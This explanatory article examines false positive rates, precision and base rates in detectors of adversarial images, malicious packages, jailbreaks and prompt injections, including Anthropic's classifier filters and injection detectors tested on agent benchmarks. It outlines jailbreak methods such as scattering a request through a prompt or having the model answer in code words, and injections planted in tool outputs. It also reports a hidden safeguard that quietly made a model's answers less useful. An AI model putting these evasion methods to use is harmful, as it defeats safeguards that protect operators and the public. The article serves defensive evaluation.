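In their October 2026 work on Lipschitz margins, Zhang and colleagues used this idea to guarantee that a detector catches every successful attack within an ℓ2 budget ε. Let q(x) be the margin of an input, meaning the highest class score minus the second highest. To turn a cat into a "dog", an attack first has to close the cat's margin q(x) and then open a new margin q(x̂) in favour of "dog". If the network has Lipschitz constant L, a change of size ε can shift the difference between two scores by at most √2 × L × ε. Therefore

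q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 × L × ε

The detector receives only x̂, so it can't use the margin of the original input, q(x). It therefore uses the worst case, q(x) = 0, and rejects every input with a margin below √2 × L × ε, because no successful attack within the budget can have a larger margin.

The same rule rejects harmless images near the boundary between two classes. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71. If a clean picture of a cat has a margin of 0.3, an attack can make the network label it "dog" with a margin of up to 0.41. The detector rejects the attacked picture, but it also rejects an unaltered picture of a dog with the same margin, because it uses only the margin. A more accurate network could have fewer images near the boundary. But any input within ε of the boundary might be an altered image from the other side, so a detector built without assumptions about what natural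 images look like has to reject them all.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on SortNet, a network with a known L of 1. Every successful attack on CIFAR-10 within the budget is provably caught, at these false positive rates:

| ℓ2 budget ε | FPR |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% |

For comparison, they report an FPR of 86% at ε = 0.5 for a detector that rejects inputs whose certified radius, calculated with SortNet's own method, is below ε. But a margin q is below √2 × L × ε exactly when the radius q/(√2 × L) is below ε, so the two rules are the same if they use the same L and the same radius formula. The improvement presumably comes from how each method calculates the radius, not from detection itself.

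Tramèr's construction needs only half the threshold, so at a budget of 1.0 it would use the threshold for 0.5 and reject 58.5% of clean images instead of 95.0%. However, it can miss attacks that start from images near the boundary, while the stricter rule catches them. Tramèr's measure already counts those images as errors because the detector rejects them even when unaltered, but an attacker can deliberately start from one.

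#### Networks without a known Lipschitz constant

For ordinary networks, the known bounds on L are too loose to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each input. The detector runs a ten-step attack on the input it is checking and measures how far the margin falls. Let q be the margin at the input and q′ the margin of the same label after the attack, which is negative if the label has changed. The estimate is

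L′ = (q − q′) / (√2 × ε)

The basic version of the detector rejects the input if q + q′ ≤ √2 × L′ × ε. The right-hand side equals q − q′, so the condition simplifies to q′ ≤ 0. The estimate cancels out, and the detector rejects an input exactly when the ten-step attack can change its label (or produce a tie). Palumbo and colleagues used nearly the same test, but their search covered a quarter of the attacker's budget, while this one covers all of it.

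The false positive rate is therefore the share of clean images whose label a short attack can change. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.5, the rate was 92.7%. A refined detector, which also measures the distance to a nearby point with a high margin, rejected 93.6% of clean images.

Training the classifier to be more robust lowers the refined detector's false positive rate (FPR), because fewer clean images then lie within ε of a decision boundary. The table gives this rate for three versions of the same network design.

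| Training of the classifier | FPR at ε = 0.1 | FPR at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.9% | 93.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 13.8% | 51.5% |
| Adversarial | 7.6% | 32.2% |

The refined detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks in all of these tests. Training with noise, which doesn't require generating attacks, produced about two thirds of the improvement at ε = 0.5. But both kinds of training give up the detector's main advantage, that it works with an existing classifier. Zhang and colleagues don't report the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network, so the 32.2% doesn't count any harmless images that the network accepts and then mislabels.

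Even at this lower rate, most of the clean images the detector accepts are ones the classifier could already have labelled correctly under attack. The detector helps by rejecting attacks on the remaining images instead of letting them cause wrong answers. Whether that is worth rejecting a third of all harmless images depends on what the system does after a rejection.

The guarantee is also weaker for ordinary networks. It holds for an attack only if L′ is at least as large as a value that depends on the original image. Researchers can check this in an experiment, but an operator who receives only the altered image can't. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.5, the refined detector caught every attack in the main test, and 78.8% of the attacks met the condition for a proof.

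Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack that searches for the wrong label with the largest possible margin. The detector still caught every attacked image, but only 30.5% met the condition. Using the largest of several estimates of L raised this share to 99.0% but added 5 percentage points to the false positive rate in the main test. On ImageNet, up to 0.9% of the attack's attempts changed the label and evaded the refined detector. These rates are empirical, and an attack that searched for images on which the detector's ten-step search gets stuck might succeed more often.

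All these results are for small ℓ2 budgets. When Zhang and colleagues tested the refined detector with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, it caught every attack but rejected 90.5% of clean images.

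## Why a low false positive rate can still mean mostly false alarms

Anyone who handles a detector's alarms needs to know its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, as well as its false positive rate. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Tests often use about as many attacks as harmless inputs, but attacks may be very rare in real use, so a detector that did well in tests can produce almost nothing but false alarms.

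### From error rates to precision

Suppose a service receives N inputs, of which a share b are attacks. The detector correctly flags N × b × TPR attacks and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × FPR harmless inputs. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N and gives

precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

If a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% screens a million inputs, 100 of which are attacks, it flags 95 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Its precision is 95/10,094, or 0.94%.

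Catching every attack would raise precision only to 0.99%, whereas cutting the FPR to 0.1% instead would raise it to 8.7%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only 95 harmless inputs, an FPR of about 0.0095%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, finding that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits its performance.

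Image detectors are far from achieving such rates. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, feature squeezing would raise about 580 false alarms for every attack it caught, based on its CIFAR-10 results.

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's FPR was below 0.0095% would also take about 31,500 harmless images without a single false alarm. If the detector flagged none of the 10,000 clean test images in CIFAR-10, that would show only that its FPR was below about 0.03%, at the same confidence level.

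### Why accuracy and area under the curve hide the problem

The detector in the example is right on 989,996 of the million inputs, an accuracy of 99.0%. A detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.99%, because it is right on every harmless input. When attacks are rare, accuracy mostly measures how a detector handles harmless inputs.

The same thing happens with real data. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) built a detector for malicious software packages and ran it on about 92,000 new releases from PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. They found 216 malicious packages, a base rate of 0.24%. The table shows the detector's results at five threshold settings, each with a maximum FPR.

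| Maximum FPR | Malicious packages caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 70.1% | 0.75% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 90.0% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 99.1% | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 99.8% | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 99.8% | 68.8% |

At the 10% setting, the detector is 90% accurate, but 98 of every 100 alarms are false. A detector that flagged nothing would be 99.76% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy in the first three rows and almost the same as in the last two.

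Another common summary is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, often written AUC or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through a hypothetical defence against faked video and voice calls that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate calls. The area under the curve is the same however rare attacks are, but precision is 47.6% if 1% of calls are attacks, 8.3% if 0.1% are, and 0.9% if 0.01% are.

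The area also averages over every threshold, including many that no operator could use. Two detectors can both have an area of 0.95 and differ completely in practice:

- Detector A gives 90% of attacks a higher score than any harmless input. The other 10% of attacks get scores like those of harmless inputs.
- Detector B gives every attack a higher score than 95% of harmless inputs, but the remaining 5% of harmless inputs score higher than any attack.

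On the million inputs, detector A can catch 90 attacks with no false alarms, while detector B can't catch any without also flagging at least 49,995 harmless inputs.

The order of real detectors can also reverse in this way. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) compared two detectors of prompt injections and found that the one with the slightly better overall ranking did worse at FPRs below 10%. That detector's precision fell from 89.3% with nine harmless inputs per attack to 7.0% with 999. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.879 but a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of the agents' runs were attacks.

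Developers still often lead with the area under the ROC curve. For example, *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) summarises its detector's improvement over earlier ones as 14% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet by this measure. An operator can't use such a figure to work out how many alarms to expect, because that requires a TPR and an FPR at one threshold.

### When rejecting flagged inputs pays

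Low precision isn't always a reason to give up on a detector. Rejecting flagged inputs prevents some successful attacks and turns away some harmless inputs, so it pays, compared with having no detector, if

b × TPR × cost of a missed attack > (1 − b) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

In the example, rejection prevents 95 attacks and causes 9,999 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than about 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true when the attack is malicious software that could spread to thousands of computers, but probably not when it makes a photo app label a cat as a dog.

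The rule only compares using the detector with not using it, so a setting can pass even when another would be better. Suppose a missed malicious package does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. At the 10% setting, the detector prevents 196 × 100 = 19,600 units of harm and causes 9,152, so it passes. But moving from the 1% setting to the 10% setting catches only 16 more packages and adds 8,371 false alarms. That is 523 for each extra package, far more than 100, so the 1% setting is better. The 1% setting is also better than the 0.1% setting, because it catches 88 more packages and adds only 8 false alarms for each.

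The base rate and the costs in the rule are rarely known. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision for a plausible range of base rates, and reporting it separately for kinds of request whose base rates differ.

### Reviewing alarms instead of rejecting inputs

An operator can also change the costs. If a person reviews each flagged input before anything happens to it, a false alarm costs some of the reviewer's time and a delay for the user, instead of a rejection. Reviewing pays if

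precision × cost of a missed attack > cost of one review

This assumes that reviewers recognise every real attack. They have to look at true alarms as well as false ones, so the total number of alarms matters to them, and that depends on how many inputs there are.

Montaruli and colleagues set the same detector very differently for two users. For PyPI's maintainers, they chose a false positive rate of 0.1%. PyPI started scanning for malicious software in 2020 and stopped two years later because of too many false positives. Its maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for this work and need about a minute per alarm. Over 37 days, the detector caught 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms a day. Checking the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week.

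Montaruli and colleagues conclude that this fits the budget. But a maintainer can't know whether an alarm is false before reviewing it, and reviewing all the alarms would take about 33 minutes a week. The setting also misses 124 of the 216 malicious packages. At the 10% setting, PyPI would have had about 250 alarms a day, which would take more than four hours to review.

The second user was a multinational software company that cared only about the packages in its own products. Those packages had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days, few enough for the company to use the 10% setting, which catches about 91% of malicious packages on PyPI, without too many false alarms. It got 46, or 1.24 a day. None of the company's packages was malicious during the study, so every alarm was false and precision was zero. Still, a few minutes of review a day is little work for protection against a break-in through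 a supplier's code, although the study couldn't measure how many attacks the company would have caught.

A second detector can check the flagged inputs instead of a person. In the example of a million inputs, suppose this detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 86 attacks and 100 harmless inputs remain flagged, and precision rises from 0.94% to 46%. Usually the errors will be related, since a strange but harmless picture can trigger both detectors. If the second detector flags half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 remain and precision is 1.7%.

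Checking fewer inputs can also help. Ho and colleagues suggest checking only when the stakes are high, such as during a large money transfer, where attacks are more common. Suppose 50 of the 100 attacks occur among 10,000 payment requests. A detector that checks only those requests would raise about 48 true and 100 false alarms, for a precision of 32%. It would miss the other 50 attacks, so the approach makes sense only if those attacks matter less.

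The response to an alarm can also be milder than a refusal. Ho and colleagues argue that more false alarms may be justified when the response is to call back before a large transfer than when it is to block routine calls. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, offers to connect the user with a human when it won't answer a question.

### Repeated checks and unfamiliar inputs

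Operators choose a threshold that should give a certain FPR on harmless data. The share of harmless users or tasks that run into a false alarm can be much higher, even if the detector works as designed. If a detector wrongly flags each harmless input with probability f, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each check has a 1% false positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6% over 10 checks, 39% over 50 and 63% over 100. An AI agent that is checked at each of 50 steps, and stops at the first flag, would fail on 39% of harmless tasks. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1% over 20 checks, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%.

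The same formula applies when several detectors check one input and any of them can reject it. *CivicShield* estimates that its layers of defence would together refuse 7.8% of legitimate questions if each could block a question independently. The target is less than 3%, which it hopes to reach by having most layers add to a risk score instead of blocking. Both numbers come from estimates in earlier literature, not from tests of the system.

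Errors often aren't independent, which usually makes the combined FPR smaller. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) checks each action of a programming agent against 23 rules and notes that the share of harmless actions with any false flag depends on which errors occur together. With an FPR of 1% for each rule, that share would be 1% if all the rules erred on the same actions, 20.6% if they erred independently, and 23% if no two erred on the same action. Measuring it requires counting the harmless actions with at least one flag.

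Harmless inputs may also differ from the ones used to set the threshold, like the medical images that SAEgis wrongly flagged. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a detector with a threshold set on one collection of conversations flagged all 120 harmless conversations from another. Some unusual inputs resemble attacks. *BELLS-O* (2026) found that every specialised jailbreak detector it tested flagged, on average, more than 25% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

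A false positive rate is an average over a mix of harmless inputs, so it changes with the mix. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. If a tenth of the harmless runs were difficult, the overall rate would be about 14.5%, and if half were, it would be about 25%.

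The difference can also mean fewer false alarms. The software company's detector was set for an FPR of 10% but flagged only 2.9% of the releases, perhaps because packages that a large company relies on look less suspicious than the average upload to PyPI.

### Attackers who want false alarms

An attacker may also raise the false positive rate on purpose. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts so that a detector would flag them while the classifier behind it still gave the right answer. A moderator who looks at such a text sees a correct classification and an apparently pointless alarm. If this happens often enough, the moderator may ignore the detector, or the company may switch it off.

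Rusert tested three detectors on news articles and film reviews and reported false positive rates of 12% to about 80%. These figures closely match the drops in the detectors' accuracy, so they seem to be increases over the rates on unaltered text. The accuracies imply total rates of about 25% to 97%. The classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or rose. Short texts were the most vulnerable.

Three people then judged 40 altered texts and 40 unaltered ones, along with the detector's verdicts. They agreed with the detector on 41% of the altered texts and 87% of the unaltered ones. This is weak evidence about trust, because there were only three judges, they often disagreed with each other, and nobody measured whether they would stop using the detector.

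Whether these alarms are false depends on the detector's purpose. Somebody tampered with the texts, but they aren't adversarial examples because the classifier still gets them right. An operator who knows that such attacks exist could treat a burst of apparently pointless alarms as a warning. The alarms still take up reviewers' time. At a minute per alarm, 20 of them would use up all the time the PyPI maintainers have for reviewing alarms in a week.

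A partial remedy is to overrule the detector when the classifier is very confident, because ordinary attacks tend to lower the classifier's confidence. For one detector on news articles, this raised accuracy on texts altered to provoke false alarms from 34.9% to 82.6%, but it lowered detection of ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%. The remedy may fail against an attacker who knows about it, which Rusert didn't test. Retraining another detector on the altered texts helped less, and its accuracy under a new round of the attack stayed below 17%.

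### Pooling evidence over many inputs

If a single alarm is weak evidence, an operator can wait for more. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers networks with few hackers among many users, where acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that include a waiting time before the operator responds.

A newer approach, *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), tests a whole batch of incoming images at once by comparing it with a set of images known to be clean. The test measures how widely the images are spread out in the classifier's internal states and how strongly each image's representation reacts to random noise, both of which attacks tend to change.

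To set the threshold, the test mixes the clean reference images with the batch, splits the mixture at random many times, and measures the difference between the two parts each time. It flags the batch if the real difference between the batch and the reference images is larger than about 95% of the random ones. A clean batch then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, if its images come from the same source as the reference images.

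When every image in a batch was attacked, the test flagged essentially all batches of only 10 images on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. An adaptive attack lowered this to 81.8%, but the test still flagged all batches of 30. Under a different adaptive attack, which searched for very small changes, the test flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50. A recent detector that checks images one at a time caught none of the images from that kind of attack.

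The results are much weaker when attacks make up a small part of the batch. The table gives the share of batches flagged at a budget of 8/255, using 100 clean reference images. About 5% of batches would be flagged by chance.

| Attacked images in the batch | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
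| 1% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

When attacks make up 1% of the batch, the test does barely better than chance. Halving the share of attacks halves the difference between the batch and the clean images, while random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. Detecting attacks at half the share therefore takes about four times as many images, and going from 10% to the 0.01% in the example of a million inputs would take about a million times as many. Enlarging only the batch doesn't help much, because the 100 reference images also vary randomly, so the reference set has to grow with the batch.

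Base rates matter for batches as well. Suppose one batch in 100 contains attacks and the test catches every such batch. A 5% false alarm rate still produces about five false alarms for every true one. Even a correctly flagged batch may consist mostly of harmless images, so rejecting all of it would punish many users for one person's attack. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest slowing down the source of the images, or passing the batch to a person or to a detector that examines each image.

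Harmless changes in the incoming images can also set off the test. On newer photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, its two measurements wrongly flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of clean batches instead of 5%. Zhou and colleagues showed that a threshold fitted to the new photographs could lower the false positive rate to 1% and still catch over 99% of attacked batches at 4/255. However, an operator would first have to notice that the images had changed.

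Batches are most useful when the operator can group inputs so that attacks are together. If one account sends most of the attacks, a batch from that account may consist almost entirely of attacks, even though only one in 10,000 inputs across the whole service is an attack. The attacker can respond by using many accounts or by sending mostly harmless images, which lowers the share of attacks in each batch.

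## What false positives cost in filters around language models

Operators of language models use detectors for two purposes. A harm filter checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks help with things like chemical weapons. Here the possible attacker is the user, so a false positive turns away someone with a legitimate question. An injection detector checks outside material, such as web pages, emails and database records, before the model reads it. If it wrongly removes harmless data, an honest user's task can fail even though nobody did anything unusual.

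The best harm filters refuse about 0.05% of ordinary chat traffic, while one injection detector flagged more than 90% of the harmless inputs in a test. Much of the difference depends on how closely the inputs resemble those used to train and calibrate the detector.

### A filter trained from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers are harm filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a list of written rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, prohibit help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Language models then produce most of the training data:

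1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks.
4. The developers add harmless requests collected by contractors, to keep false positives down.
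5. They train smaller language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

The training data includes generated attacks, so the method isn't attack-free.

The 2025 system has two filters. One checks the whole prompt before the model answers. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If an estimate exceeds a threshold, the filter stops the answer. Users can therefore see the answer as it is written, but a single high estimate can cut off a long, harmless answer. To account for this, training gradually shifts from judging each estimate separately to judging the highest estimate so far.

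### What the 2025 version cost

Sharma and colleagues first invited people to attack a prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people made a serious attempt and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count.

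However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Nobody could offer such a filter to the public, so the result is weak evidence of how a usable one would perform.

An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, used smaller models, more categories of harmless content and new thresholds. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below fixed limits on three sets of test requests. This version lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests and increased the compute needed to answer users by 23.7%.

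In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the increase was not statistically significant. It was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the filters affect students and chemists more than the average suggests.

A broader constitution also leads to more refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, which cover all four kinds of weapons, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the increase for chemical weapons alone.

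In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a filter for chemical weapons content in a week-long demo. The 339 people who got past at least one of the demo's eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got past all eight, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. The demo made attacks easier because a grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic didn't update the filter during the week.

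### The 2026 successor

Separate filters for prompts and answers can miss attacks because each checks only half of the exchange. An attacker can scatter pieces of a request through a harmless-looking prompt, or have the model answer in code words that mean nothing without the prompt. These disguises make the model less capable by varying amounts. One reduced a Claude model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32.3%.

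Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) therefore replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This used 50% more compute than the two filters had. To reduce that, they first screened exchanges with a filter that needed less compute and sent only the ones it flagged to the exchange classifier. The first filter can have many false positives because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

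In the final system, the cheap filter is a linear probe. While writing each token, the guarded model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state. The probe multiplies each number aᵢ by a learned weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The probe adds almost no work because it uses numbers the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

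The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful and a harmless exchange can begin with the same sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's error in proportion to e raised to the power of the probe's score. If an exchange had only two scores, −3 and 3, their weights would be about 0.2% and 99.8%. This gives very little weight to errors on an innocent beginning and a lot to a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't stop an answer.

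The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger filter's. The combination works well partly because the two make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less similar to each other than the scores of two separate filter models were.

The table compares four versions. A high-risk find is an attack that gets more than five of eight prohibited questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

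| System | Compute, compared with the previous generation | High-risk finds | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two filter models in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and larger filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the previous generation added 23.7% to the model's own compute, as in 2025, the final system adds about 0.8%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for one of Anthropic's larger models.

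The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because there were so few finds. If the previous generation and the final system were equally easy to break, the final system would have had at most one of their 14 combined finds about 15% of the time. The three newer versions together provide somewhat better evidence, with 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous generation's rate. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two filter models, using automated tools and considerable effort.

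Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The older figure is an increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations, for a filter that covered only chemical weapons, while the new one is the share of individual queries refused in a month of traffic. The table offers a closer comparison, in which refusals fell by only about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate versions, so its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

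The 0.05% of queries that the filter refuses includes any real attacks it catches. In a million queries, it would refuse 500. If one query in 100,000 were an attack, at most ten of those refusals would be justified, a precision of no more than 2%. The filter would then refuse at least 49 harmless queries for each attack it stopped, which could still be worthwhile because the attacks concern weapons that could kill many people.

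These figures show that a low false positive rate is attainable on familiar traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the first two versions in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations, and both refused an even smaller share of Anthropic's own traffic. Unusual users may see more false positives. For example, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

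### Filters that cover a whole subject

Refusals rise sharply when a filter has to cover most of a subject instead of a few weapons. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology because it believed the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. The filters send flagged requests to a less capable model, which answers them instead.

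Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says that the filters sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified triggers, so it isn't a false positive rate. An average over all users is also a poor guide to how often the filters trigger for biologists. If 1% of sessions were about biology, blocking every one of them would add only 1 percentage point to the average.

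Many of these false positives were intentional. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks to be more certain of catching harmful ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which has the same effect as lowering a detector's threshold.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, created new training data and retrained the filter. In its tests, diversions of biology requests fell by about 85%. The announcement gives no absolute rate, so the rate could have fallen from 2% of requests to 0.3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%. Anthropic also says it checked that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful requests, but it doesn't say how many the filter misses.

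The update let Anthropic correct a large number of false positives without retraining Fable 5, which is a practical advantage of filters. By Anthropic's account, waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Developers can also respond to a new jailbreak by adding examples of it to the filter's training data. But attackers who know how a filter works can adapt to it, even after an update.

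A better filter can't remove every false positive, because a legitimate request and a harmful one may be identical. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

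Only information about the user can separate two identical requests, so both companies restrict access. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists looser filters on several other models. OpenAI planned to open the most advanced security functions of its GPT-6 Astra model to a group of testers first, and to other defenders later. Approval reduces false positives for the users who get it, but they have to apply, and legitimate users without it still face the stricter filter.

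### Diversions, documents and flagged accounts

For many harmless users, an answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal, provided they know about the switch. Someone who doesn't know that a filter has wrongly flagged their request may trust a worse answer and has no reason to rephrase the question or try another tool. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard that made its answers less useful when it classified a request as being about developing advanced language models. Software blogger Simon Willison reports that Anthropic apologised after protests and made the safeguard visible.

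Diversions also affect researchers who test models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. The diversion rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%.

A harmless question can also trigger a filter because of material that comes with it. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the security filter for Anthropic's Opus 5 model checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and the output of connected tools. A user who asks for a summary of a report on a computer virus could trigger a diversion. Diversions for security reasons are less frequent with Opus 5 than with Fable 5.

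OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors and adds fewer unnecessary warnings. OpenAI ran this comparison on deliberately difficult conversations and without its production filters, so the results measure over-refusal by the model itself, not how often the filters block harmless users.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If OpenAI wrongly flags an account, the false positive may affect many later requests.

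### Injection detectors on harmless data

An AI agent that uses tools reads far more than the user's question. To pay a bill, it may look up an invoice, an account balance and a list of past payments. An injection detector checks each of these tool outputs before the agent sees it. If the detector wrongly flags one, the operator removes the data or stops the task and asks a human.

In October 2026, Liu tested fifteen such detectors on the kind of data that agents read. The main difficulty was finding tool outputs that were certainly harmless. Two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attack, so every output was harmless by construction. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks, which simulate customer service for a shop and an airline.

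Liu created attacked outputs by planting injections in the data and running the same calls again. An output counted as attacked if it differed from the one in the clean run. Searching for the text of the injection would have missed some cases, because AgentDojo inserts line breaks when it prints long text.

The table gives the results for eight of the detectors, with false positive rates at each detector's default threshold. For the last three columns, Liu set a separate threshold on each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of that benchmark's harmless inputs. BIPIA is an older benchmark in which attackers hide injections in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

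| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | AgentDojo tasks stopped | FPR, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
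| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs but would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because one flag stops a task and the average task has about 3.5 outputs.

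A detector can have a low false positive rate on ordinary text and a high one on agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Detectors that did badly on one agent benchmark usually did badly on the other. For about five in six pairs of detectors, the one with the higher false positive rate on AgentDojo also had the higher rate on τ-bench. There were exceptions, such as Prismor, whose rate was 6.5% on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench.

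Horizon-Labs did best overall. It flagged none of 339 outputs, but this shows only that its false positive rate on such data is probably below about 0.9%. If attacks are rare, most of its alarms could still be false.

### Why success on one benchmark doesn't carry over

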